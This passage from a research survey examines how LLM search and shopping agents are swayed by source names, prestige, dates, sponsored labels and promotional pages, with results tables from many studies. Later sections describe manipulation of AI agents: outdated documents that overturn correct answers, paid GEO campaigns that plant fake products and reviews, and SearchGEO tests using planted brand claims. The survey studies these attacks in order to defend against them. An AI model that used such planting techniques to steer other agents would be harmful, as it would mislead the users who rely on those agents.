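| Model | No change | Same price added to both | Told that the site has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
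|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in all five models, which suggests that they had used the site as evidence about price. But most of the preference remained in GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5 27B. These three models may have used the site to guess other missing details. Or, because each product kept its own site in this test, they may have been responding to something in the product's text.

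An experiment with product brands comes closer to a case where no details are missing. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When the real brand had clearly worse specifications than an invented rival, they chose it only 1.7–4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product.

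The brand therefore worked mainly as a tiebreaker. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found that shopping agents respond strongly to the details they see. A higher customer rating made 14 of 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so an agent that relies on them may not choose well.

Song's agents chose the less fitting item far more often than Chu and Hou's models did, but they had much less complete information. Chu and Hou listed the same specifications for every product, and their invented brands had no bad reputation. The contrast supports the view that names matter most when details are missing. However, when the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, GPT-4o mini chose it 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet only 22%. Claude Sonnet's preference for the known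 brand may not be an error, because a known brand's record could reasonably outweigh a tiny difference in ratings.

### Prestige and academic papers

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the models 250 research questions, each with ten papers, and asked for the one paper that best addressed the question. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped the publication venues, authors' details and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers.

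The models changed their choice 39.2% of the time, tending to favor whichever paper now looked more prestigious. Some changes may have been chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt. In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none.

Jinadu and colleagues call this bias because the prompt asked only how well a paper addressed the question. An abstract usually makes the subject clear, so the venue should add little to a judgement of relevance. But an abstract can't show whether the analysis is sound, and publication in a selective journal is some evidence that it is. A model that favours prestigious venues would therefore poorly serve a user who wants the closest match, but perhaps not one who wants the most dependable paper.

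### How a name becomes a shortcut

Song and colleagues also tested whether training could create a source preference. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair it is shown. Three small models learned to choose between two products, one of which met one more requirement than the other. The products carried the names of invented sites, such as Kelto and Varnis.

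The requirements alone determined which product was the better answer, but the researchers controlled how often each name appeared on the better product. They then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements.

| How often the better training product carried the first name | How often the trained models chose that name |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

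The models had learned to treat the name as a sign of quality, and they kept doing so when quality was equal. The same method could also remove a preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50–52% of the time.

Real sites differ in how well their items meet requests. Among the 20 sites that appeared most often for each model, those whose results met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. A model that learned from such data to favor certain sites would often choose correctly, and would err mainly when a usually weaker site had the better item. The experiment shows that preferences can arise this way, but not that existing models' preferences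 did.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a pattern that this account doesn't easily explain. Across 102 models, the usual answer was Nike when the request was to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when it was to recommend one. The two answers differed in 26 of 42 product and service categories. Parikh traced this difference through training in three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage. At the DPO stage, the share choosing the recommended brand over the more obvious one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points.

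The training data contained almost no examples of these choices. In 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one family of models, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge training answers passed on a more general preference, but doesn't know exactly how. If so, balancing how often each brand appears on the better item might not remove the brand preference, because the brands hardly appear in the data.

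Parikh also gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it for recommendations in all 42 categories, but it never searched. An agent that answers from memory has no current prices or specifications to compare with a brand's reputation.

### Telling a model what to look for

Telling models to ignore a cue mostly failed in these studies. Khan and colleagues' models still favored certain news outlets, and Song's agents hardly changed when told that a site had no relation to price. Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents kept their position preferences when told to ignore position. In Jinadu's study, a mild instruction to disregard prestige made GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 change their choices more often when the researchers altered the papers' details. Such instructions also reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its influence.

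Instructions to look for something worked better. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. It chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. When told to focus on delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Allouah's agents also responded as intended when asked to be price-sensitive. Users with a clear priority can improve their results by stating it.

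Telling Song's agents that the other shop was usually cheap also reduced the preference. But this approach requires knowing which shop a model avoids, and the claim may be false. Supplying the price is safer because it gives the agent evidence about the item. An agent that opened both listings could often find the price on its own. Song's agents couldn't open pages, so we don't know how much of their preference would have remained if they had read the full listings.

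## Can models tell whether a document is still current?

An agent that opens a page has to decide whether its contents apply at the date the question is about. The page's date is only a clue, because an old page can still be correct and a new one can already be wrong. In experiments, newer dates seem to raise a page's ranking. But models also follow outdated documents, even when they could have answered correctly without them.

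### Publication, replacement and validity

Three questions about a document are easy to confuse: when it was published, whether a newer one exists, and whether the old one is still true on the date being asked about.

A recent date doesn't guarantee recent content. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor. A page may get a new "last updated" date when its publisher corrects a typo, even if nobody has checked any of the advice.

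A newer document doesn't always replace an older one. A 1990 law still governs if parliament hasn't changed it, even if a commentary on it was published in 2026. A document can also stop being valid when no newer version exists, as when a journal retracts a paper.

Sometimes an older version of a document is the right one to use. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. This is unlawful because the law at that time required a judge's order unless waiting would endanger the investigation. A new version, in force since 24 August 2017, lets the police order the sample themselves in such cases, but a question about the March stop still has to be answered from the old text.

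In another of their examples, a tenant objects by email on 20 February 2025 to a landlord's notice of termination. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter, but since then an email has been enough. An agent that relied on the old text would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection was invalid.

Each version of a law is valid for a period, and it is current for a question if the date asked about falls within that period. At best, a publication date shows an agent roughly when the period began. The agent also needs to know when the period ended, and that date is often in a different document because it wasn't yet known when the old one was written.

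### Do models favor newer dates?

In 2024, Chiang and Lee gave models yes-or-no questions with one web page supporting each answer, then swapped the pages' publication dates. The swap could change most models' answers. The pages' visual appearance also strongly affected Claude 3's answers.

Fang and colleagues measured how dates affect rankings. Seven models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) ranked 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 TREC queries. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rank them again. The top passage got a date in 1926, the next one a date in 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last. A model that simply put the newest passages first would have almost reversed the list.

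No model went that far, but passages with newer dates moved up in every model's rankings. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, and that of the top 50 became 0.3 to 1.25 years newer. Since the dates were a year apart, a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked an average of 4.8 places lower than those in the old top ten. Llama 3 8B shifted the most, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B shifted the least.

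Some of this shift may come from models ranking the same passages differently a second time, regardless of dates. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership would make it newer. A second ranking with the same date on every passage would have shown how large this effect was.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues asked four of the models which of two passages was more relevant, using pairs that human assessors had graded as equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, the models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 9% (Qwen2.5 72B) to 25% (Llama 3 8B) of pairs. A model with no real preference might have switched after any change to the text. But Chiang and Lee's results also suggest that dates have an effect, so dates probably did sway models of that generation, though less than these figures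 suggest.

### When the old and new versions both turn up

A preference for newer pages should help when a search returns both an outdated page and its replacement. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*, using facts that changed on Wikipedia during 2024. For each change, a language model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The researchers gave 10,000 of these questions to three open models. The prompts included the current date, each passage's date and an instruction to prioritize the most current information.

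In the results below, every prompt contained the current passage and two on-topic passages that didn't answer the question. The remaining answers were noncommittal.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage added | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
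| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The order of the passages greatly affected accuracy, although their dates should have settled which one to use. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88.0% of the time when the passages ran from newest to oldest and 74.4% when they ran from oldest to newest. Qwen did better with the newest passage last, at 61.7% compared with 40.8%. Even six passages that didn't answer the question had little effect on Llama 3.1 70B.

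Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the search results. Their search engine returned an outdated document in the top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When they gave newer documents more weight, it returned an outdated document for 50% of questions, but a current one for just 70%.

These questions were all about the present, so a model that always trusted the newest relevant passage would have done well. The test therefore can't detect models that reject old documents too readily. The outdated passages also came from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and the two versions may have been harder to tell apart than old and new pages from different sites.

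### When an old document overturns a correct answer

An agent may find only an outdated document, even though the model learned the current answer in training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) presents 317 cases in which official guidance or rules changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

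The researchers first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short outdated document, labelled with its year. In one version of the prompt they gave no instruction about the document, and in another they told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table shows how often the models stopped answering correctly when given the document.

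| Subject | Qwen2.5 7B, no instruction | Qwen2.5 7B, told to follow | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

The figures from tests that didn't instruct the model to follow the document are a better guide to ordinary searches, because a model that follows the document when told to is only obeying the user. In those tests, one old document still led models to abandon 15–44% of their correct answers.

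Larger models were also affected. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5, tested in June 2026, lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model was given the same instruction, so the GPT-5.5 results may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

An agent needs to reject outdated documents without distrusting all documents, because current ones can correct its errors. Without documents, twelve models correctly answered only 61–90% of questions about recent medical reversals, compared with 88–100% of questions about older reversals. When six open models read an up-to-date document on a medical question they had got wrong, they corrected their answer in 97–100% of cases.

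Recognizing that a document is outdated doesn't always stop a model from using it. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded when asked about their status, but it also wrongly gave 39 of the 87 current ones the same label. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem without such an instruction. Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly 36% of the time when it recognized the outdated passage as outdated but failed to recognize the current one as current, compared with 4% when it judged both correctly.

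### Dates and expiry dates

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models used the same document differently when the question's date changed. For 50 of the reversals, they asked each question twice, changing only the date in the prompt. The first date fell while the old document was valid, and the second fell after it had stopped applying. A model that accounted for the change would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

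Given only these dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. The 7B and 8B models improved much less.

The end date makes the task far easier, because the model only has to check whether one date is later than another. Without it, the model has to recall that the guidance changed, and when. Failures without the end date may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as poor reasoning. An experiment on the models' internal workings supports the view that they compare dates. When activations for the question's date were copied from one prompt to the other, the model's preferred answer changed accordingly. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers.

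In practice, the date when a document stopped being current is hard to find. Ranking newer documents higher partly makes up for this. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that weighted a document's recency and its similarity to the question equally. With correct dates, the rule reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o lost in medicine and law. It never selected the up-to-date document when the dates were wrong.

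### Old law for old facts

A rule that favors new documents gives the wrong result for the driver stopped in March 2017. Prior and colleagues built a set of 312 questions to test for this error and its opposite. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from dated versions of six German statutes, and legal experts validated them. Some questions depend on an amendment made after the models' training, as in the tenant's case. Others depend on a version no longer in force, but they give only the facts and their date and don't mention that the law has changed.

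GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did badly on questions about new amendments when they answered without web search. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed a marked bias towards newer law when they answered questions about older law. Web search produced uneven gains.

Two retrieval systems did substantially better than models without retrieval on every type of question. Both took the date of the events from the question and discarded every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date, so the model couldn't choose the wrong version.

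This method requires a collection that records the start and end dates of each version. Germany has no official, machine-readable database of past versions of its federal laws, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website, buzer.de. An agent searching the open web may find many pages about the current law but none with the text that applied in March 2017.

### Checking citations against an incomplete record

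Some systems have an LLM judge check whether the documents cited in an answer are still in force. The judge may also receive an amendment record, which shows which documents have replaced others and when. Such records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how judges deal with these gaps.

They used 48 pairs of technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes an index of all its replacements. For each pair, they wrote or matched four answers to a question about which document specified something on a given date:

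- The answer cites the old standard after a new one has replaced it, which is an error.
- The answer correctly cites the new standard.
- The answer correctly cites the old standard, because the date is before the replacement.
- The answer correctly cites a different old standard, which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the newer document. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned the replacement from the abstracts, so the judge had to infer it. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

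The correct answers prevent a judge from doing well by rejecting every old document. In a pilot, Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 errors but also rejected 43 of the 48 old citations that were correct on their date. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B. With only the texts, Claude wrongly rejected three of the 48 correct citations, and the other models rejected none.

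With a complete record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup program could have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The judges could still have caught these errors by comparing the texts.

In the table, the first number is how many of these 24 errors the judge caught. The second is how many of the 48 updated standards it wrongly flagged as invalid.

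| Information given besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record, "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record, "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Record, labelled an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| Record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

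All four judges caught fewer errors when they had the record, and they passed most of the errors they missed without comment. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although 12 of the 24 gaps were the same as before. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference.

In another run, the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had apparently detected many of the problems it was not flagging. GPT-5.5 reported a conflict twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

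### Why warnings bring back false alarms

With the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the replaced standards they had started to miss, but their false alarms also returned. The record's entry looks the same whether a standard is still in force or its replacement is missing from the record. A judge that stops relying on the entry has to decide from the texts, and judges had already mistaken some updates for replacements when they had only the texts.

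A careful judge would still give an incomplete record some weight. Suppose the texts make it 80% likely that a newer standard has replaced the old one, and the record omits a share m of all replacements. If the record shows no replacement, the probability that there was one is:

0.8m / (0.8m + 0.2)

If the record omits half of all replacements, the probability that the document has been replaced is 67%, and the judge should still flag the citation. If it omits a tenth, the probability is 29%, and the judge should probably let the citation pass. The record can also settle a doubtful case. If the texts make a replacement only 60% likely and the record omits half of all replacements, finding none there lowers the probability to 43%.

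With the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 flagged exactly as many updated standards as they had without any record. They seem to have stopped using the record rather than weighing it against the texts, though they couldn't have made this calculation precisely because the warning didn't state how much was missing. Without a warning, a judge has some reason to assume that m is close to zero and trust the record, so whoever supplies an incomplete record without disclosing the gaps is partly at fault.

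When the judges had only the texts, they seem to have treated similarity between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. Every updated standard they flagged had almost the same title as the newer one. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements when the titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they weren't. Relying on similarity may work well for internet standards, since a new version often repeats much of the old abstract. It would work less well for contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes.

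### Finding fresh facts is a different skill

Other tests measure whether agents can find recent information. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests models on news events that took place after their training. On 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, 13 models, each allowed up to five searches and five page visits, scored between 11.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 84.5% (DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking). GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with the researchers' search software and 90.0% with OpenAI's own. Without internet access, it scored 21.5%.

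The questions in *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are much harder. Each requires an agent to combine several facts, and its answer depends on information that became available in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions correctly with web tools and 9.0% without them. People with a web browser solved 22% of a sample of English and Chinese questions within two hours.

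An agent can do well on these tests without being able to judge whether a document is still valid. The question writers for LiveNewsBench were told to avoid answers that might change, so the agent rarely has to choose between an old answer and its replacement. The tests are hard mostly because the agent has to find the right pages and combine what they contain. An agent that always believed the newest page could score highly and still apply the wrong law to the driver stopped in 2017. An agent that compares versions well might score badly because it couldn't find the news story.

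Models that rely on search snippets may miss signs that a document is out of date. In LiveNewsBench, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question but opened only 0.6 pages, relying mostly on snippets. A snippet can be enough to answer a question about last week's news, but it may leave out a notice at the top of the page saying that a newer version has replaced it.

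## Do models notice when a source has something to sell?

An accurate, up-to-date page can still push readers towards a worse decision when its publisher profits from what they decide. For example, a company that makes a blood pressure monitor knows the device's cuff sizes, memory and battery life better than anyone else, so its website is the best source for those details. But the website is a poor source on whether to buy the monitor, because the company is unlikely to recommend a rival's product, even a better one.

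*Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), a psychological study of how people learn from advice, separates a speaker's competence from their motives. The manufacturer is competent on both questions, but its motives distort only its answer to the second. An agent has to judge each of the manufacturer's claims separately, as with the drug maker's press release.

Sellers can reach an agent through other people's pages as well as their own websites. Publishers of affiliate reviews earn a commission when a reader buys through a link. In sponsored placement, a seller pays a shop or search engine for a prominent position. Sellers also use generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or editing pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. They sometimes hire a firm to do this, and readers may see no sign that anyone paid for the pages.

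A commission can make a competent reviewer's advice on blood pressure monitors nearly useless, even if the reviewer reports every cuff size correctly. Suppose half of all monitors are good, and an unpaid reviewer recommends 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A monitor that this reviewer recommends is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If a commission leads the reviewer to recommend 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, the probability falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40), or 54%, hardly better than the 50% chance from picking a monitor at random.

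### Picking out promotional pages

*RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognize pages like these. The benchmark has 255 multiple-choice questions on the steps of a web search, from planning to reasoning. In one group, the model has to act as if it were writing a report and mark every page that is low in quality, potentially misleading or less credible. Three specialists in language processing decided the correct answers.

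Each model answered the questions with and without hints. The hints described three kinds of page to look for: company sites that are mainly promotional or focused on revenue, sites where any user can upload content, and unofficial or unverified sites. In the table, an exact match means the model marked all the right pages and no others. F1 gives partial credit.

| Model | Exact match, no hints | Exact match, hints | F1, no hints | F1, hints |
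|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 25% | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 35% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B | 5% | 38% | 55% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 35% | not given | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | 35% | not given | 83% |

No model got more than 40% of the questions exactly right. A later version of the paper added GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did no better than older models. Lin and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that models often accepted a page because it seemed informative, even if its origin was questionable.

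The hints made a large difference to the two Qwen models and little to DeepSeek-R1. Judging by the published percentages, this group has only 20 questions, so each is worth five percentage points, and the differences between the best models could easily be due to chance. The hints may also have helped by telling the models what the specialists counted as a bad page. The scores are low partly because Lin and colleagues discarded any question that every model in a preliminary test had answered the same way.

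The benchmark doesn't report separate scores for promotional pages, so a model could have recognized all of them and made all its mistakes on user-uploaded content. Models also have to judge each page as a whole, so one that followed the hints strictly would reject the monitor company's website even as a source for a report on cuff sizes.

### Discounting a paid recommendation

A more direct test is to tell a model that someone is being paid and see whether it believes the recommendation less. Few researchers have done this outside science, where the question is usually who funded a study. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a 2011 finding that people consider research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

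The closest test is by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*. They compared models with a theory of how a rational listener treats advice. In the theory, a speaker chooses what to recommend according to a mixture of two rewards:

R = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

λ measures the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about personal gain. If λ is low and the speaker earns a lot from a sale, the speaker would recommend the product whether or not it was good, so a rational listener should infer little about its quality from the recommendation.

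Wu and colleagues gave models short invented scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine. In each, one of four characters, some closer to the listener than others, recommended an option and stood to receive one of four payments. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they trusted the character, how attractive the payment was to the character, and how good the option was. The researchers then used each model's trust and payment ratings to calculate how good it should have judged the option to be, and correlated this with its actual rating.

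| Model | Correlation with the rational listener |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 |
| o1 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |

Most of the larger models discounted paid advice in roughly the right way when the prompt stated the payment. The three that reason before answering (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did so less reliably. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, which is the usual position of a search agent.

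Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand and product names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and prompt. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even then, the models mostly did worse on long segments than short ones, so the sales talk may have distracted them.

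Other differences between the experiments could explain part of the drop. The scenarios ranged from no payment to a large one, but every YouTube channel had a sponsor, and the models had to guess how much the channel gained. That may have narrowed the range of ratings, which tends to lower correlations. The models may also have considered how well the speaker seemed to know the product, which isn't part of the theory. The true quality of the 300 products was unknown, so a low correlation shows that the ratings didn't fit the theory well but doesn't prove that the models overrated any product.

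Showing models the same real review with and without a disclosure of payment would be a more conclusive test. Wu and colleagues didn't do this, and the models they tested are now old.

### Sponsored labels

Online shops usually label sponsored placements, so an agent doesn't have to infer that someone paid. Allouah and colleagues tested how such labels affected their shopping agents by giving "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" labels to products at random. They also varied prices, ratings and positions. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

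| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Customer rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models slightly penalized sponsored products. This effect was much smaller than that of the platform's own endorsement, and both effects persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page.

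A seller would still gain from paying, because sponsorship also buys a better position, and an agent that discounts the label but not the position removes only a small part of the seller's advantage. Allouah and colleagues estimate that moving the product from the bottom row to the top row and adding the "Sponsored" label would raise its share from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, about 20% with GPT-4.1 and only about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

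It is hard to say how large the discount should be. Paying for promotion doesn't make a product worse, and the experiment assigned the labels at random, so neither label was evidence of quality. In a real shop, "Overall Pick" might reflect sales and returns, or what earns the shop most. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) suggests that agents may discount labelled advertising while amplifying signals that look organic or authoritative. If so, sellers have a reason to prefer unlabelled promotion.

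Product descriptions are one form of promotion. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and agent, but in the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone case with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also found that adding persuasive phrases to inferior options could lead models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to pass over the best one.

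The company that runs the assistant can also have a commercial interest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that users can scroll past or block an ordinary web advertisement because it is separate from the other content. This is harder when a chatbot makes the sales pitch in its own words. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, who picked sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot argued for them than when the books had the usual placement in search results. The sponsored books were chosen at random. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people in the chatbot group were not significantly less likely to keep the book, so it isn't clear that the persuasion left them worse off. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine how models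 handle conflicts between the company's interests and the user's, such as when a sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal one.

### GEO as a business

On 15 March 2026, consumer rights day, an exposé in China revealed that AI platforms had recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. The *Beijing Youth Daily* (2026), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, also mentions fake reviews that influenced people's choice of coffee machine, and invented experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals. Three months later, the newspaper found that the trade had continued under new names, such as "source management". The buyers include many small brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms, and makers of high-margin health devices and cosmetics.

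Providers of generative engine optimization (GEO) promise a place among an AI system's top three recommendations for anywhere from 9.9 yuan (little more than a dollar) to several thousand, according to 古廿 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*. They can't guarantee this, because the answer may change with the model, the wording or the user's account. Some GEO is harmless. For example, a company that corrects outdated facts about itself on the web improves AI answers.

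*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. No other pages discuss an invented concept, so a tool that searches for it has little else to find. The nonexistent wristband is more worrying because it had to compete with real ones.

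In the most common form of self-promotion, a company publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* covers 18,084 questions about software on six search and AI platforms. Between 34% and 47% of the "best of" lists these platforms cited were self-promotional. Of those, 87% ranked the publisher's product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. Both firms work in marketing, so they have their own interest in the subject.

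AI systems don't always recommend the company whose page they cite. Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, tracked 100 queries for the best product or service in various business categories on Google's AI Overviews between April and June 2026. Google often cited a company's list, but the answer might recommend the competitors named further down. Makosiewicz, in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires*, treats this as an important limit on self-promotional lists. Using a list this way would be sensible, since a company has little reason to praise its rivals falsely.

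### Planted recommendations in a controlled test

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of how often planted content changes what an agent recommends. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each has a reference answer and a planted claim that promotes a named brand. Chen and colleagues saved real Google results for the questions and replaced either the first result or the first three with planted ones, without publishing anything on the web.

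Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and six times with planted ones, each time with a different kind of misleading cue. An LLM judge decided whether each answer recommended the planted brand. The table shows how often eight of the models recommended it. The first column of figures covers all six kinds of cue, and the others cover the three that worked best.

| Model | All cues | One official-looking source | Several sources that agree | Sources that cite one another |
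|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

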